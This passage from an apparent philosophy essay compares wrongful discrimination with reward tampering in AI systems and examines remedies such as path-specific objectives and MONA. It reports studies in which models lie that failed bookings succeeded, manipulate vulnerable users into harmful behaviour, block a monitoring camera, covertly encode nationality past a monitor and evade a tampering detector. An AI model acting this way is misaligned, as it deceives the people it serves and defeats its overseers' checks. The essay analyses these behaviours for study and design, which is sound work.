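By the same reasoning, the three programmers have a claim to a job or its value, and women in general can ask the employer to drop the deduction. The women who lost only points are a harder case. Moreau thinks that people marked as inferior sometimes deserve a personal remedy. If restaurant staff ignore a customer because of his disability, they owe him an apology and a table as well as a better policy. The women who lost only points could likewise ask for an apology, but not for a job.

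Philosophers also disagree about whether discrimination violates the victim's rights. Moreau thinks it can, because people have a right to some of the freedom that discrimination takes away. In *Equality, Subordination and Methodology in Discrimination Theory*, her reply to critics, she describes a challenge from Andrea Sangiovanni, who regards the loss of this freedom as a symptom of wrongful discrimination rather than a wrong in itself. If Sangiovanni is right, a rejected applicant would have to base her claim on something else, such as the low standing the decision gives her.

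As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who thinks discrimination is wrong because it does harm could hold that the victim has a right not to suffer that harm, even if other people would gain more than she loses. Or they could hold only that her loss counts in the total, so a large enough benefit to others would defeat her complaint.

Discrimination that is bad for the victim may be good for the victim's group. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, describes an act of racial discrimination in the last days of apartheid so absurd that it undermines the system. The group gains, but the victim still seems to have a complaint. He also points out that an objectionable pattern may not make each contributing act wrong, just as global warming may not make one passenger's flight wrong. Other members of the group therefore have a stronger case against a hiring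 practice than against any one rejection.

### Who loses when a model tampers?

A model that tampers may mislead the person it is working for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to make a booking with a tool that returned an error. The users could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. A real traveller might not discover the lie until she reached the airport. The lie is arguably input tampering, because it corrupts the evidence on which the user bases her rating.

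The developer can also bear the loss. In the experiments by Jose and Stastny, models that learned to cheat without permission also misbehaved in other ways, so a developer could pay for training and end up with a model that is unsafe to release. But it is hard to say who has wronged her, since she chose the flawed tests and the software probably can't owe her anything. Unless someone sold her the tests as reliable, she has not been wronged.

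Someone who never used the model may suffer instead. In one of Jose and Stastny's evaluations, the model is a trading assistant. It learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if the authorities catch one more human manager breaking the rules, and it can fabricate a violation. In a real firm, a manager framed this way would have a complaint against the people who trained or deployed the model, even though he had no part in training or deploying it.

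Sometimes a model tampers inside a sealed test, as in Anthropic's 2024 experiment. If the developer deletes the model afterwards and nobody uses its output, the tampering doesn't seem to wrong anybody. The developer even got what she wanted if she ran the test to find out whether the model would tamper.

The sexist firing that leads to a better-paid job differs from the sealed test because the woman did lose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes local disadvantage, in one part of a person's life, from global disadvantage, in her life as a whole. Losing her old job made the woman worse off locally, though not globally. The sealed test makes nobody worse off even locally. It also involves nobody whom the model could have disrespected, so a theory that condemns the firing for its disrespect gives no reason to condemn the test. A closer match is a hiring model that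 marks down invented applicants, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, because nobody owes those applicants an apology.

A sealed test can still reveal a dangerous disposition, much as the harmless firing reveals a bad character. Tampering in the test also stops being harmless if the developer relies on the false result. If the model hides its tampering and she releases the model because of its high score, her customers may be harmed.

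### Who can give permission?

Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, tampering breaks one of the user's conditions, so a developer who wants to study it can drop that condition. If she lets the diamond agent step on the tiles, stepping on them is no longer tampering.

If an applicant agreed to lose 5 points for being a woman, her score would still depend on her sex, and she would still be worse off for it. The formula would therefore still discriminate against her, even if her consent meant that it no longer wronged her.

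Her employer cannot agree for her, even with good intentions, because the loss is hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of banning women from a job that people consider dangerous. The ban may keep some women safe, but it takes away their authority to decide which risks to take.

An applicant's consent may not settle the matter either. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that people may be unable to give valid consent to some kinds of inferior treatment, such as slavery. He also imagines a group whose members validly consent to others treating them as inferiors. He thinks nobody wrongs them, but many people would still object to the hierarchy.

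Moreau discusses a real conflict of this kind, the case of Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism who earned his living by letting people throw him for sport. When French towns banned the practice, he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that prejudice had left him no other work and that he needed a job to see himself as an equal. Moreau thinks the practice encouraged the public to see people with dwarfism as toys. Wackenheim could waive his own complaint about this, but not the complaints of others with dwarfism. The towns may therefore have had to wrong either him, by banning the practice, or them, by allowing it.

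A developer's permission has limits too. She can permit tampering in the diamond grid because she set the conditions and nobody else stands to lose. She could not permit it in the hospital software that stops asking the patients in most pain how they feel, because those patients would be harmed. An employer, however, can let a hiring model discriminate among invented applicants to study it. For both charges, a permission's validity depends on whether the person giving it is the one who would lose. The charges still differ in ordinary use, because developers do much of their work before a system affects anyone, whereas every real hiring decision affects an applicant.

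### When the reward is someone's approval

If a company trains a model on its users' approval, those users are part of the reward process, so influencing the reward means influencing a person. Williams and colleagues also simulated users considering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned not to mention the drawbacks. This went beyond gaming because the model changed the source of its reward by changing what users did and how they felt.

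Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. For incentives, they suggest the path test for instrumental control incentives, which here finds

advice → smoking → rating

As with tampering, an incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since an untrained system could produce manipulative text by an extraordinary fluke. Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They stress that this does not excuse the designers.

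Influence is covert to the extent that a person doesn't realise how the system is trying to change her. On one definition of harm, an action harms her if she would have been better off overall without it. This can be hard to judge when the action changes her tastes or opinions. Comparing her with her earlier self would make every change look suspicious, even though people change anyway, often for the better.

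Incentive and intent are facts about the system, so they give the user little to complain about if it has neither deceived nor harmed her. If it has harmed her, she has a claim to compensation for her loss. If it has influenced her covertly, she can have a complaint even if she benefits. For example, an app might secretly play on a user's guilt to make her exercise more, and she could object even if she became healthier. Her complaint would be like that of a woman whose employer bars her from dangerous work for her own good.

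A smoker who asks a chatbot to talk her out of smoking has agreed to its influence. Carroll and colleagues argue that people cannot consent to covert influence because they don't know about it. Perhaps she could agree to covert influence in general terms, as patients do when they join a trial knowing that some of them will receive a placebo. But the developer could not consent for her, just as an employer could not consent for a job applicant.

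Influence over approval can also involve something like discrimination. In another of Williams and colleagues' experiments, users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave the other users appropriate advice. People with a particular personal trait therefore got worse advice because it earned the model better ratings. Some philosophers count disadvantaging people for any trait as discrimination, while others include only traits such as race and sex that affect many areas of social life.

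### Redress after the event

Discrimination law offers both individual remedies and remedies that change a practice. Moreau lists reinstatement, compensation and damages for injured dignity among the individual ones. Courts and tribunals can also order quotas, education for the discriminator or new hiring practices. In one of her examples, an employer requires staff to be clean-shaven, although some people, mainly of African descent, have a condition that makes shaving very painful. Exempting one employee would deal with his complaint, but letting everyone choose whether to shave would also help his colleagues without singling anyone out.

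In the scoring example, the employer could reconsider all 100 applicants without the deduction and offer jobs to the three women. If it has no jobs left, it could pay them for what they lost. Dropping the deduction without doing either would help only later applicants.

When a model has learned bad behaviour, rolling it back to an earlier version works much like dropping the deduction. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which probably contributed to the problem. It completed the release on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's account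 doesn't establish that the model changed what users liked, so it may only have been gaming their approval, but a rollback works for either problem.

OpenAI also disclosed that, before the launch, some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It admitted that its release notes had contained too little information, and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These measures protect future users, but the fuller account lists nothing for people who had already acted on the model's advice.

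Retraining is less certain to work than a rollback. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate of tampering in Anthropic's 2024 experiment at under 1%. Neither retraining the model not to game its tasks nor training it to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training itself. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, so a developer could easily have thought the problem was solved. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

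None of this gets the traveller her flight. The company has to find out which bookings failed, tell the customers and make the bookings again. Each remedy depends on what the company or employer has kept:

| Remedy | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Reconsider an application | The application as the model received it, the version of the model, the cut-off and the other applicants' scores |
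| Pay damages | Who would have got the job without the bias, and what it paid |
| Change a hiring practice | Results for each group before and after the change |
| Roll back a model | Saved earlier versions, with test results for each |
| Retrain a model | The training episodes, the reward for each and any signs of tampering |
| Disclose the problem | Who used the faulty version, and when |
| Correct the affected work | What the model did, recorded separately from what it said it had done |

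The rejected applicant needs evidence of how the model would have answered if the applicant's details had been different. A but-for test provides this by rerunning the model with those details changed, so an employer who deletes names to prevent bias should keep them somewhere the model can't reach. If the model's answers vary between runs, the employer also has to run each version many times. The traveller only needs to know that she has no booking, which the tool's error message would show. But the developer needs to know how the false reports affected the model's ratings in order to repair it.

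A record is also useless if the model can tamper with it. If a coding model writes both the program and the only report on its tests, the developer can't use the report to find out which customers received faulty work. The developer can roll the model back only if they saved a version from before the misconduct started. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, training lasted only 24 steps, and wider misconduct rose during it as the models began to cheat, so a single version saved at the end would have been too late.

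### Can the mechanism be the same if the victims differ?

Someone who thinks discrimination and tampering are both forbidden-path influence can accept all these differences. The same plumbing fault can flood the owner's flat or the neighbour's, but the owner owes compensation only to the neighbour. Moreau likewise treats the athletics rules as a single case of discrimination, although they wronged different people in different ways. Carroll and colleagues' account of incentives also helps this reply, because it applies the same path test whether an agent gains by changing a tile or a person.

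A difference in victims therefore does not prove a difference in mechanism, though the mechanism doesn't determine who may permit the influence. In the diamond grid, the developer can permit the agent's action to affect the reward settings. If the action affects reward through a user's mood, only the user can permit it, and only if she knows about it. When an applicant's sex affects whether she gets a job, even her agreement may not be enough, because other women have a complaint about the practice that she cannot waive for them.

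## Can one design change prevent both wrongs?

If discrimination and reward tampering have the same mechanism, one design change might prevent both, even though they wrong different people. The mathematics gives some reason to hope so. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the paper that defined path-specific effects in general form, uses hiring as its legal example. In it, Judea Pearl quotes an American court's view that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

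In Pearl's definition, a change in the cause travels only along the chosen paths, and every other arrow carries the value it would have had without the change. He also pointed out that a policy can switch off a path without fixing the value of any variable. If the law forbids interviewers to ask about an applicant's sex, and nothing else reveals it, any remaining preference must come through other things that sex affects, such as qualifications.

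Someone who defends the unifying claim can describe both remedies as removing an effect along a particular path. A fair employer removes the effect of sex along the path sex → score, and a careful designer removes the effect of an action along the path action → settings → reward.

But an employer who drops the 5-point deduction for women removes the path itself, whereas the designer of the diamond grid may have to leave the tiles in place. If so, she removes the path only from the calculation that the agent learns to maximise, and a tile still flips when the agent steps on it.

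### Scoring an action without its tampering

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's political beliefs are delicate for a recommender because it may be unethical to rank them. A share price is delicate for a trading program because deliberately moving it may be illegal. A reward function is delicate because, once changed, it may no longer impose the penalty its designer wrote for changing it.

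Their method, the path-specific objective, has four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph that separates the delicate part from everything else.
2. Choose a baseline, meaning something else the agent could have done.
3. Predict what the delicate part would have been under the baseline.
4. Train the agent to maximise the reward each action would bring if the delicate part took that predicted value.

In symbols,

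score(action) = reward(action, delicate part under the baseline)

Strictly, the path-specific effect is this score minus the reward for the baseline, but subtracting the same number from every action's score doesn't change which action is best. The prediction in step 3 must not depend on the action the agent is choosing. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by changing the prediction, and the incentive would return.

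Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trusted policy and use what happens to the delicate part under it. A designer who can't do this can use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or hold it at its current value.

The choice matters in the diamond grid, where the settings start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Suppose there is one of each:

| What the agent does | Reward received | Score with present settings | Score with settings after a visit to the user |
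|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Flips the diamond tile and delivers both | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers the diamond | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Removing an incentive to tamper does not correct a reward function that was already wrong. Both baselines remove the gain from flipping the tile, but only visiting the user makes the diamond worth more than the rock.

Everitt and colleagues had already analysed both ways of scoring. An agent that scores future states by its current reward function may still resist correction. To prevent this, they have the agent plan as if it would keep following its current function. The agent then has no reason to walk around the user. The user corrects the settings, and from then on the agent collects diamonds, though it may have to take back a rock it has just delivered.

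This works only if the reward function affects nothing except the agent. If others can see the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

The last column of the table corresponds to what Everitt and colleagues call a counterfactual reward function. The agent works out what its settings would have been if it had followed a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It may therefore ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under that policy. It still has a reason to find out what the user would have wanted, and Everitt and colleagues worry that it might interrogate the user by force.

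### Asking about one action and taking another

A designer may not be able to predict what the delicate part would have been. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) by separating the action an agent takes from the action it learns about. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other.

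For example, suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button also adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. If the agent is rated on the action it takes, pressing gets 10 and working gets 1. If it instead takes each action half the time and asks for a rating of a separately drawn action, the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever action it asks about. On average, working then gets 6 and pressing gets 5, which keeps the 1-point lead that working has in the supervisor's true ratings.

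Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push or throw. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered in 18% or 26%, depending on the learning algorithm, and separating the two actions reduced these rates to 6% and 12%. An agent whose feedback was out of reach also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so much of the remaining tampering may have been accidental. Adding a tampering detector to the standard agent did not help, because the agent learned to evade it.

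The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. That assumption would fail if a chatbot's flattery gave users a taste for flattery, because the ratings of flattering answers would then rise more than those of other answers. The supervisor also has to judge an action's long-term consequences accurately.

Farquhar and colleagues treat this method as a path-specific objective whose baseline is a second draw from the agent's own policy. Scoring by the current reward function is also a path-specific objective, with the function held at its present value.

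### An ice cream and a person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself.

An ordinary agent barges and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. If the researchers subtract 11 for barging, its total is −1. The modified agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so barging gains it nothing, and it takes the long path for a reward of 1. The method is for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty, though in a world this simple the designer could have trained the agent with the penalty instead.

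If the person falls in by accident, the modified agent takes the short path. The researchers gave it a 10% chance of making a random move at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident. It then used the open path, averaging 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for barging. Its objective gives it no reason to help the person out of the river.

The modified agent's choice of path still depends on where the person is. Farquhar and colleagues usually want this, because an agent that ignored changes in the world would do its job badly. Their remedy lets an agent *respond* to the delicate part and removes only its reason to use that part as a means. In a discrimination case, the complaint is about the response itself. Hiring software that offers women a worse contract treats sex as a given and responds to it, much as the modified agent does with the person's position.

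A second simulation shows that the remedy is limited even against manipulation. A recommender shows articles on ten topics to ten types of user and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users grow more interested in whatever it shows them, so it can get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate but allowed the recommender to win users' loyalty, which they considered a fair result of good service.

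In 100 runs with different random seeds, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, whichever baseline the researchers used. But tastes still drifted, as they did even with a recommender that picked topics at random. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it keeps showing people the same topics. Ward and colleagues therefore say that path-specific objectives do not help with echo chambers. One could add a penalty for changing users' preferences, but this would bring back some of the bad incentives.

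### Blinding an employer and correcting a score

An employer can block a path of influence on a decision by withholding an input, which is known as blinding. But if the input carries both permitted and forbidden effects, the employer may prefer to keep it and correct the score.

Consider a woman with a coding certificate but none of the hobbies in the earlier hiring formula. She scores 65 (50 + 20 − 5). Dropping the deduction for being a woman gives her 70. To correct for the hobby as well, while still counting it, the employer has to estimate whether she would have had one as a man. The answer depends on how the noise works, even though everyone agrees that 70% of men and 20% of women have such a hobby:

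| Assumption | Woman without a hobby | Woman with a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Every woman with a hobby would also have had one as a man | gains 6.25 | no change |
| Having a hobby as a woman says nothing about having one as a man | gains 7 | loses 3 |

Both assumptions fit the same data and raise women's average by 5 points, but they can put different women at the top of the list. Path-specific objectives have a similar difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot determine the effects the objective requires. An employer therefore can't calculate them, though the designer of a simulated world can by building in the necessary assumptions.

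*FairPFN* (2025) presents a model meant to automate this kind of correction by removing the causal effect of a chosen attribute from predictions based on tables of data. The model was about as accurate as an uncorrected one. But when it reduced the effect of race, its predictions became more strongly correlated with sex, so correcting for one attribute does not guarantee correction for another.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies path correction to text. The designer can remove direct effects, indirect effects and associations that come from a shared cause. The designer can also exempt a path, such as the one through education when the model generates salaries. The method moved the chosen effects close to zero in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but it needs a credible causal diagram, and an expert may have to correct a diagram generated by a language model.

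*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) edits a model's internal activations, as Karvonen and Marks did. It measures fairness by comparing the model's predictions for a person's record and an altered copy. A score of zero means the two predictions match. A language model makes the copy by changing the protected attribute and anything that attribute could plausibly have affected. An automated check compares the altered copies with a causal graph estimated from the data, but a copy that passes may still not show what would really have happened.

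### Swapping the remedies

Suppose the university applies the tampering remedy to its grade predictor, with race as the delicate part. No prediction changes an applicant's race, so

accuracy(prediction, race under the baseline) = accuracy(prediction, actual race)

The new objective is identical to the old one.

*Agent Incentives* uses different remedies for its two examples. It removes an input from the grade predictor, but for the recommender it keeps the inputs and changes the reward. The new reward is the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes. That model must not learn from users whose tastes earlier posts had changed, because it would then reward the recommender for changing tastes.

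The remedy for discrimination, hiding the variable, doesn't stop the diamond agent from tampering, because the agent can learn that a certain square leads to more reward without seeing what is on it. Hiding the settings could even do harm. Unlike an employer, who should not respond to an applicant's sex, the agent should respond to a corrected reward function, and if it can't tell when the user has made a correction, it may go on delivering rocks.

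Blinding is still part of one remedy for tampering. The agent that accepts correction plans as if it would never see later versions of its reward function. This imaginary blindness closes the path

action → later reward function → later action → reward

so the agent has no reason to protect its current function in order to control its own future behaviour. But it would still gain by flipping tiles if it did not also score the results by its current function.

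The tampering remedy can also help with some discrimination. A blinded employer may choose rules to shape the workforce, as with the height rule. Suppose software chooses a hiring rule for the restaurant with racist customers, using data on the profit from each rule but not on any applicant's race. A skills test produces good service worth 100 and a mixed staff, which costs 20 in lost business. Hiring friends of the current staff produces service worth 90 and an all-white staff.

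| Hiring rule | Profit | Profit with the racial mix held at the skills test's level |
|---|---|---|
| Skills test | 80 | 80 |
| Friends of current staff | 90 | 70 |

The software would choose the second rule if it maximised profit. With a path-specific objective, it chooses the skills test instead, because keeping Black applicants out no longer raises a rule's score. This remedy failed on the grade predictor but works here because a hiring rule can change the racial mix of the staff.

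The design change would not prevent every exclusion. If friends of the staff provided service worth 110, the second rule would score 90 and the software would choose it. The all-white staff would then be a side effect, but rejected applicants could still complain of indirect discrimination. The restaurant would therefore have to check who gets hired as well as what the software gains.

### One method tested on both problems

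In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one training change on two relevant tasks. In the first, a model had to assess loans without considering nationality. In the second, an agent could block the camera that monitored it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of rewards that come later. The new method trains each action only on its immediate reward. To encourage useful plans, that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how much the action will help later. The agent then has no control incentive over later states and rewards, although it could still gain by misleading the overseer.

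In the camera task, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so blocking the camera let the agent score twice. The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under the new method.

In the loan task, a language model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. A monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the rewritten applications, but they still conveyed it indirectly. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the original application, the model's performance fell sharply.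 With the new method, the same change made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that one design change can sometimes prevent both wrongs. It worked because nationality could reach the decision only through something the model itself had written:

nationality → rewritten application → decision → reward

The loan model could raise its later reward by shaping what it would read, much as the other agent could by shaping what the camera would record. Training on immediate reward removed both incentives. But the loan task also relied on hiding the original application from the model when it decided. If the model had decided directly from the original, using nationality would have raised its reward at once, and training on immediate reward would still have encouraged this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that their method can't prevent misconduct that is rewarded within a single step.

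The overseer's opinion must also not depend on the actual outcome. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision and the approval depended on the result, and disguised references to nationality reappeared.

A realistic overseer may be hard to build. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the researchers' released results to confirm that an ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases, while an agent with ideal approval never did. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with trained classifiers, using much shorter training runs. The best of these agents never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% with ideal approval. Heath thinks this agent had not learned enough.

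### Questions to answer before cutting a path

Suppose a tutoring program chooses exercises for schoolchildren and learns from their ratings. Its records include each pupil's sex and estimated confidence.

The designer should first ask whether the program can change the variable. It can't change a pupil's sex, so a new objective would achieve nothing in that case, and she has to examine what the choice of exercises depends on. But the program can change a pupil's confidence, so if overconfident pupils give higher ratings, it has an incentive to make pupils overconfident, and hiding the confidence estimates won't remove that incentive.

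She also has to decide whether the program may respond to the variable. An anxious pupil may need an easier start, so the program should probably have access to the confidence estimates but get no credit for ratings it gains by inflating confidence. She may not want the program to respond to a pupil's sex at all, even indirectly through a first name or a hobby.

To withhold that credit, she needs a baseline for confidence, either today's level or an estimate of what it would be after a term with an ordinary teacher. Today's level is easier to measure, but using it gives the program no credit for higher ratings that come from a justified gain in confidence.

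The program might change pupils' confidence even if it has no incentive to. For example, easy exercises might make pupils overconfident even if the program picked the exercises at random. She would then need to limit the easy exercises directly, whatever the program's objective.

Finally, she should look for paths through the program's earlier output. If the program writes notes after each lesson and reads them before the next, the notes could reveal a pupil's sex long after she has deleted it from the records. To find out, she could change the pupil's sex in a copy of the original records, run several lessons, and see whether the exercises differ.
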